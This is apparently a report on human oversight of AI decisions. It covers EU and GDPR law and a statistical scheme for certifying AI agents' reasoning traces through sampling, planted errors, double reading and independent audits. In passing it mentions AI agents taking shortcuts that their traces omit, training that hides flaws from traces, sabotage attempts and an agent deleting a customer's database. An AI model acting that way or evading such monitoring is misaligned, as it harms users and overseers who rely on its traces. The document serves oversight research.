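Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, detect malfunctions, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The person must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. For some systems that identify people from a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

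The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 lists what an overseer must be able to do but sets no minimum for how many errors she must catch. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says exactly how to comply, which is a little unfair given that list. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment were free to overrule the AI, yet few said without prompting that it had got worse.

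An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and rest solely on automated processing. Courts have therefore had to decide how much human involvement is enough. In 2021, when drivers challenged Uber over blocked accounts, an Amsterdam court accepted that the company's staff had made the decisions. An appeal court disagreed in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown what its employees contributed or how qualified they were, and regarded their role as little more than symbolic.

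In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in the *SCHUFA* case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the law just by having an employee send the rejection.

The largest penalty so far came from the Dutch data protection authority. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, reports that it fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for fully automated decisions about drivers and for failing to inform them. Uber is appealing and says people are now involved in these decisions. Unlike California's $500, a fine of that size could pay for a great deal of human review.

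### Could a careless reviewer produce the evidence?

The table lists the main kinds of evidence that these rules or their drafts accept. The early-judgment standard was one of several proposed in Colorado in August, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

| Evidence of real review | Where it counts | How a reviewer could have it and still miss errors |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Colorado | She reads every page but doesn't recognise the flaw |
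| Authority to overrule | Colorado, California privacy rules, Article 14 | She never uses it, or uses it in the wrong cases |
| Expertise | Colorado | Errors are rare, and she no longer expects one |
| Other information | Colorado, SB 947 | It repeats the same faulty data |
| Past overrides | Colorado | She overruled the software when it was right |
| Specific written reasons | Colorado's August draft | She decides first and finds the reasons afterwards |
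| A judgment recorded before seeing the output | One standard proposed in Colorado | She gives up a correct judgment once she sees the AI's answer |

These records can show that nobody reviewed a case much more reliably than they can show that a review was good. Nobody can judge a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's times are strong evidence that its doctors didn't judge the claims. Ten minutes per claim would still have been weak evidence that they caught mistakes, because the radiologists who missed planted cancers also had time, authority and expertise.

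Overrides are the hardest to interpret. A low rate, like users' rare refusals of AI commands, may mean that the reviewer is careless or that the software is good. Hennis suggests that reviewers should overrule a system often enough to prove that they can, but counting overrides without checking them can favor the worse reviewer. Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong. A reviewer who rejects 200 at random will on average correct four mistakes and create 196 new ones, leaving 392 errors. Another who rejects only 100, all of them wrong, leaves 100 errors.

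Planted errors would give a more direct answer, and a company could use invented cases so that no real person is affected. Ten affidavits with the loan documents missing would have exposed Stephan, since he didn't check for attachments. None of the evidence in the table measures a reviewer's sensitivity in this way.

### One person's case and a sample of many

These laws mostly protect the person affected by a particular decision, so a certificate based on a sample would probably not satisfy them. If an employer's AI rejects 100,000 applicants and an expert reads 299 of its reasoning traces, no human has considered the other applicants. Likewise, when an employer relies primarily on software to discipline a worker, SB 947 requires corroboration for that worker, and finding few errors in other workers' cases doesn't provide it.

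Even the 299 may not have had the review that Colorado's rules require. The decision-maker must analyse substantial information besides the software's output, and a trace comes from the same software. An employer would have a weak case if its expert had read the AI's account of an applicant but not the application.

Sampling can still help a company oversee the software as a whole. Under Colorado's August draft, developers had to explain how to monitor their systems, including by analysing aggregate data where appropriate. An overseer under Article 14 must also be able to detect malfunctions, which is hard for someone who sees one case at a time.

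Reviews on request are a poor substitute for that kind of monitoring, because the people who ask for them aren't a random sample. Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims, 5,000 patients appeal, and reviewers correctly overturn 2,000 of the denials. At least 2% of the denials were wrong, but if nobody has examined the other 95,000, the figure could be as high as 97%. Carefully reviewing a few hundred of those uncontested denials, chosen at random, would narrow the range considerably.

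## What the cases share, where they differ, and a worked scheme

The table compares the nine cases on the five conditions that a sampled certificate has to meet.

| Case | Record shows what matters | Fair sample | Reviewer notices | Free to report | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training that altered traces | Not always | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Not the problem | Retraining can hide more |
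| Financial audits | Mostly, with outside documents | Yes | Often tests too little | Client pays | Inspections, corrected accounts |
| Document review in lawsuits | Yes | Yes, if nobody filtered first | Experts often disagree | Own lawyer, but an opponent can object | Search continues |
| Smear rechecks | Usually | Partly random | Rarely | Laboratory gains little | Corrections, sometimes closure |
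| Approval of agent commands | Yes | Every command | Rarely | Yes | Command blocked |
| Reader experiments | Yes | Not tested | Depends on the flaw | Yes | None |
| Expert checks of derivations | Yes, for written steps | No | Usually, but not always the same step | Mostly | Correction |
| Gujarat audits | Yes | Plants knew the dates | Yes, when they measured | Only under the new arrangement | Severe only for the worst polluters |
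| Signatures without review | Usually | Every case | Nobody looked | Employer set the pace | Late |

Reviewers miss flaws in most of these cases, for different reasons. Smear recheckers expected healthy slides, coders were busy with something else, and Cigna's doctors never opened the files. Often, the reviewer or her employer also loses money by reporting a problem. People have handled sampling better than they have handled missed flaws or these financial incentives, so a large sample alone gives little assurance.

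Training can change what later AI traces contain without anyone intending it, a weakness the other records don't share. Factories in Gujarat could clean up for an audit, but a lawyer's grading of some old emails doesn't change the others. Reviewers of AI traces also have no invoice or second measurement to compare with a model's stated reason. However, a certifier can rerun an agent and can plant errors far more easily than a laboratory can plant slides.

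### Sizing the sample

Suppose a developer's models produce 100,000 traces a month, and the tolerable flaw rate is 0.5%. If reviewers catch 60% of flawed traces, the formula for clean samples shows that they must review 998 traces and find no flaws to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. At 20 minutes per trace, the review takes about 333 hours, or a month's work for two experts.

The 60% is an estimate. If it comes from a test in which the reviewer caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 74%. At 45%, she needs 1,330 clean traces, which take 443 hours to review.

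Even then, the certifier can't quite claim 95% confidence, because she can be wrong in two ways. A reviewer whose true sensitivity is 45% or lower has up to a 2.5% chance of catching 30 of the 50. The reviewer also has a 5% chance of flagging nothing in the sample even if the flaw rate is 0.5%. At worst, these risks add up to 7.5%. To keep the total at 5%, the certifier can allow 2.5% for each, which requires 1,638 traces.

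Adding the risks is pessimistic. If the certifier averages over the sensitivities that fit the test result, treating them all as equally plausible beforehand, a sample of 998 has a 5.4% chance of missing a 0.5% flaw rate, which is hardly worse than 5%. The argument for a larger sample is that the certificate should be sound even if this reviewer is weak. At a true sensitivity of 45%, the risk of missing that flaw rate with 998 traces is nearly 11%.

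Planting more errors can take less work than reading more traces. If the reviewer catches 120 of 200 planted errors, the lower end of the interval rises to about 53% and the sample falls from 1,330 traces to about 1,130, so 150 extra planted errors replace about 200 ordinary traces. The certifier can also reuse the result in later months if the traces and the reviewers stay much the same.

These figures cover only flaws that appear in the text. If 63.6% of the model's shortcuts appeared in its traces, as at the end of Google's accidental run, the reviewer's sensitivity to shortcuts would fall from 60% to 38%, and she would need 1,569 traces. The certifier can make that adjustment only if someone has measured how much the traces leave out.

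A certificate that makes a separate claim about each of ten kinds of task requires far more traces. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the permitted error equally among such claims, so each would get 0.5% instead of 5%. At 60% sensitivity, each kind of task would then need 1,764 clean traces, for a total of 17,640.

### Leaving room for a few flaws

A rule that allows no flaws would reject many good systems. If the true flaw rate is 0.1%, a fifth of the tolerable rate, the reviewer has a 45% chance of finding at least one flaw in 998 traces. The developer would fail in nearly half of all months and would soon have reason to argue that the test is arbitrary.

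The certifier can allow a few flaws if she sets the limit in advance and reads more samples. The next table is based on 60% sensitivity and a risk of at most 5% of passing a system with a 0.5% flaw rate.

| Confirmed flaws allowed | Traces to read | Hours | Chance that a system at 0.1% fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 998 | 333 | 45% |
| 1 | 1,580 | 527 | 25% |
| 2 | 2,097 | 699 | 13% |
| 3 | 2,583 | 861 | 7% |

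Allowing two flaws seems a reasonable compromise because it roughly doubles the reading but cuts false failures by more than two thirds. With the cautious sensitivity of 45%, this rule requires reading 2,796 traces, which takes 932 hours.

The limits apply to confirmed flaws, so a second expert has to check every flag. Surveys of tapeworm infection instead raise the limit to allow for false alarms. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* gives a rule under which a region can pass with up to 14 positive tests among 500 people, although the target is a prevalence of 1%. If investigators overestimate the test's false-alarm rate, they set the limit too high and may wrongly declare the region free of disease. Checking a few dozen flagged traces is safer than assuming a reviewer's false-alarm rate stays constant.

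### Flaws too rare to sample

Some flaws matter even if they occur only once in 100,000 traces. At 60% sensitivity, ruling out that rate would take about 499,000 clean reviews, which is five times the developer's monthly output and about ninety years of full-time work. Even reading every trace wouldn't guarantee finding a flaw that rare. If a month's traces contain one attempt at sabotage, an expert who reads all 100,000 has a 60% chance of noticing it, compared with 0.6% for an expert who reads 998. Meletis and colleagues make the same point about infections, where proving complete absence would require a perfect test of every individual.

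A certifier can instead ask how likely the next trace is to contain a kind of flaw she hasn't seen. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If the reviewer reads 2,097 traces and finds two flaws of different kinds, the estimate is 2/2,097, or about 0.1%. At that rate, around 95 traces in a month's output could contain flaws of a new kind.

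*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper limit on this probability that stays valid however often a tester checks it. A developer can therefore stop testing once the limit is low enough, whereas extending an ordinary sample after a disappointing result raises the risk of passing a bad system. On real coding-agent traces, the method gave tighter limits than simpler methods based on Good–Turing. An AI judge can supply some of the labels, provided that testers obtain correct labels for others.

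Rare flaws remain a problem because the method only limits the combined probability of all unseen kinds. A limit of 0.1% still allows one severe flaw in every thousand traces. The method also can't account for a kind of flaw that the people supplying the correct labels never recognise. For sabotage, the certifier has to rely more on other evidence, such as restrictions on what the agent can do.

### Whether a second reader is worth the cost

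Having two experts read each trace can raise sensitivity, but it takes more readings in total. If each expert catches 60% of flaws and their misses are statistically independent, both miss a flaw 16% of the time, so together they catch 84%. The sample then falls from 998 traces to 712, but the number of readings rises from 998 to 1,424.

A second reading of the same trace adds less than a reading of a fresh one because the first reader has already caught most of the flaws. At a flaw rate of 0.5%, reading a fresh trace has a 0.3% chance of finding a real flaw, while a second reading of the same trace has a 0.12% chance of finding one the first reader missed. A certifier who wants to limit the flaw rate should therefore give the second expert different traces.

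If the experts tend to miss the same flaws, a second reading catches even fewer additional ones. With a correlation of r between their misses, the chance that both miss a flaw is 0.4² + r × 0.4 × 0.6.

| Readers of each trace | Combined sensitivity | Traces | Readings | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 998 | 998 | 333 |
| Two, independent misses | 84% | 712 | 1,424 | 475 |
| Two, correlation 0.2 | 79% | 755 | 1,510 | 503 |
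| Two, correlation 0.54 | 71% | 842 | 1,684 | 561 |
| Two, identical misses | 60% | 998 | 1,996 | 665 |

The two intermediate correlations come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which measured whether six AI systems tended to catch the same errors planted in astrophysics papers. The correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54.

Human readers' misses overlap too. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch mammograms that two radiologists each read without seeing the other's verdict. There were 866 cancers, including those that appeared within about two years. The first readers found 616 (71%) and the second readers found another 82, bringing the total to about 81%. Two readers who each found 71% and whose misses were independent would together have found 92%.

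Some of the missed cancers may not have been visible yet. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, note that a considerable share of the cancers found between screenings appear after the last one. If half of the cancers found between screenings in Coolen and colleagues' study weren't visible at the last screening, the first readers caught 78% of the visible cancers, but the second readers caught only 49% of the visible cancers the first had missed. The misses would still overlap, though less than in the raw figures. The second readers also produced 530 more false alarms, more than six for each extra cancer they found.

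Adding a different kind of reader may help more than adding another of the same kind. In Duijm and colleagues' study of 106,093 mammograms, a second radiologist raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. Adding two radiographers, the staff who take the images, to a single radiologist would have raised it to 75.2%. Part of this gain came from having a third reader and from following up every suspicion any reader raised. The second radiologist could also see the first one's opinion, while the radiologists and radiographers judged the images separately.

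Language models' errors overlap heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculates that the panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some "errors" may be defensible readings, but difficulty explained little of the gap between nine votes and 2.2. Most of these models are now old, but newer ones may not be more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

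Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested pairs of AI reviews on 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a leading model from another developer caught 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the improvement may have come from that model being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

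Double reading still has uses that a larger sample can't replace. If an agent deleted a customer's database, the certifier needs to know about that trace, and reading a different one won't help. A second expert can confirm flagged flaws and settle borderline cases. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* cites an analysis of the English programme in which double reading, with a further decision when the readers disagreed, found more cancers and recalled fewer women than single reading would have. A second reading of some traces can also expose a reviewer who misses real flaws, which may be harder to notice than planted ones.

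### Sending experts where the AI is least sure

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use confidence scores to decide which AI decisions an expert reviews. The scores can come from the AI itself or from a separate checker. Suppose that nobody should review fewer than 90% of the errors, so at most 10% may escape. The simplest of their algorithms does the following:

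1. It sends the expert every decision with a confidence score below a threshold.
2. It also sends her a random share of the other decisions, say 5%.
3. If she finds an error in a random check, it raises the threshold sharply, because that error represents about 20 above the threshold.
4. If she finds an error below the threshold, it lowers the threshold slightly. With these settings, each rise is 170 times as large as each fall.

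Over time, the share of errors that escape review settles near 10%. This is guaranteed even if the confidence scores are poor, although the expert then has to read more. The gap between the actual share and the target is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / E

where η sets the size of the threshold's steps, γ is the share of random checks and E is the expected number of errors. The guarantee concerns the average over the algorithm's random choices, so a particular run can do worse.

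This works well when errors are common, as in Gibbs and colleagues' two safety tests, where the AI's answers were unsafe 30% and 21% of the time. But if only 0.5% of 100,000 traces are flawed, there are 500 flaws. If η and γ are both 0.01, the gap could then be as large as 200/500, or 40 percentage points, so up to half of the flaws could escape.

For rare errors, Gibbs and colleagues offer a version that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. With the same settings and a target of 0.3%, it guarantees that at most 0.5% of the month's traces contain an unreviewed flaw, which matches the tolerable rate. But the reading could take too long. If the threshold starts at 0.5, a single flaw in a random check raises it to 1.49, above every possible score. It then falls by 0.00003 per trace, so the expert must read about the next 16,000 traces, which takes over 5,000 hours. Smaller steps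 would avoid this, but with a step size η of 0.001, the guaranteed limit rises to 1.4%.

The guarantee also assumes that the expert catches every error in what she reads, and Gibbs and colleagues leave fallible auditors to future work. If 10% of flaws never reach the expert and she misses 40% of the rest, 46% go undetected. For this scheme, the certifier can borrow the practice of reading low-confidence traces and checking others at random, but she shouldn't claim the guarantee.

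### Putting reasoning to a vote

Another approach is to have many reviewers vote. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting each trace into segments and sending them to computer programs, language models or people, depending on how difficult each segment is. Reviewers commit to their votes before seeing anyone else's. A segment needs about two thirds of its votes to pass, and the trace passes if the weighted total of its segments is high enough. Reviewers who vote with the consensus earn money, and those who don't may pay a penalty.

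In their example, Huang and colleagues assume that programs never err, language models err 5% of the time and honest people 30%, up to 10% of the people are malicious, and all votes are independent. Suppose five people review a flawed segment, and four approvals are enough to pass it. Each person has a 37% chance of wrongly approving it. If their votes are independent, the segment passes about 7% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, it passes 37% of the time, no better than with one reviewer. In an expanded version of *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that errors may be correlated and suggest using different families of models.

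The expanded version says that about 84.7% of segments reviewed by five people would receive a correct verdict. Its own formula gives 39%, because a correct verdict requires at least four correct votes out of five and each vote is correct only 63% of the time. The formal safety guarantee doesn't help a certifier much either, because it limits how often sound traces fail, and a certifier worries more about flawed traces that pass.

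Tests of the first version were encouraging but small. On 200 annotated traces, TRUST was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of language models. When the researchers flipped 20% of the votes, its accuracy fell to 63.4%. In a test with fifteen doctoral students on ten school mathematics problems, the full system did better than people alone.

Paying reviewers to agree with the consensus could reward those who approve segments without reading them. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70–85% of segments are sound. If the figure is 80% and the consensus is always right, the rewards and penalties in their example give an honest reviewer with a 30% error rate at least 3 units per segment, but give a reviewer with an equally poor reputation who approves everything 4. Huang and colleagues recognise the problem and propose planting errors. When 99.5% of traces are sound,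 about 30% of what reviewers see would have to be planted errors for honest review to pay as well as approving everything.

TRUST also shows each reviewer only part of a trace, to protect the developer's secrets. This makes missing steps and contradictions between distant steps harder to notice. A certifier who can sign a confidentiality agreement is better off reading whole traces.

### A random core and a targeted list

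The certifier can combine a random sample with a targeted list of traces chosen for their risk. She draws the random sample from all 100,000 traces and uses only that sample to estimate the flaw rate. The targeted list could include traces that involve permanent changes, were flagged by a monitor, or come from tasks like those that caused earlier failures. Two experts, preferably with different backgrounds, read each trace on that list.

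| Monthly work | Readings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random core of 2,796 traces | 2,796 | 932 |
| Planted errors, mixed in | 100 | 33 |
| Targeted list of 300 traces, read twice | 600 | 200 |
| Rechecks of flags from the core | about 60 | 20 |
| Total | about 3,560 | about 1,185 |

This would occupy seven or eight full-time experts. The number of rechecks assumes a false-alarm rate of 2%.

The certifier must keep the two sets of results separate, because pooling them would distort the flaw rate, as it does with smear rechecks. A targeted list with no flaws found can also mislead. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) warns that people may take success in a specific audit as evidence of general robustness.

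A flaw on the targeted list can still determine whether the certificate is issued. If the experts are certifying that they found no attempt at sabotage, one confirmed attempt is enough to withhold the certificate, whatever the flaw rate in the core.

### Who runs the scheme and what a failure triggers

The certifier should draw the sample herself, after the developer has finalised the list of traces. An outside body should assign her at random from a pool of qualified experts and pay her from a central fund, as in the Gujarat experiment. Developers can supply the money through a fixed levy that doesn't depend on the result. Part of each reviewer's pay can depend on how well she separates planted errors from sound traces.

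*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes similar independence for a different kind of audit. Auditors would question an AI company's staff to see whether they understand the research that AI has done for them. The auditors would choose the projects, some at random, and give staff too little notice to cram. In the strongest version, audits would be compulsory and the company couldn't choose its auditor. Nobody has tried the scheme yet, but its rules for reports and failures would suit trace certification.

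Under those rules, the company can correct a draft report and appeal against the final one, and a redacted copy may be made public. A published trace certificate should include enough figures for readers to repeat the calculation. It might state, for example, that experts read 2,796 of 100,000 traces, confirmed one flaw and caught 60 of 100 planted errors, which gives a cautious upper limit of about 0.34% on the flaw rate. It also needs a scope statement listing what the experts checked and what they took on trust.

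The certifier should publish every month's result, including the failures. A system with a flaw rate of exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing in a given month but a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year, so a developer allowed to publish only its best month would often have a certificate to show for such a system.

Bodkin and colleagues use three grades: pass, conditional pass and failure. For a random core of 2,796 traces, they could work like this:

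- With two confirmed flaws or fewer, the developer gets the certificate.
- With three to 13, the result is inconclusive. The developer gets no certificate yet, and new uses of the system wait for a fresh sample. The certifier has to plan for that sample in advance and use stricter limits at both stages.
- With 14 or more, the flaw rate is probably above 0.5% if sensitivity is 60%, and the system fails.

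At a true rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 60%, the result would be inconclusive in about 24% of months, which is a reason not to treat three flaws as a failure.

When work fails an audit under Bodkin and colleagues' rules, the company pauses every release that depends on it, including internal use, until the auditors have verified a remedy. The restrictions stay in force during an appeal and also apply if the audit meeting doesn't take place in time. A similar rule could cover a developer that withholds traces. For trace certification, the remedy shouldn't include training the model on the certifier's judgments, and the certifier should check the agents' finished work as well as a new sample of traces. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release systems, and the company would have to withdraw releases it had already made.
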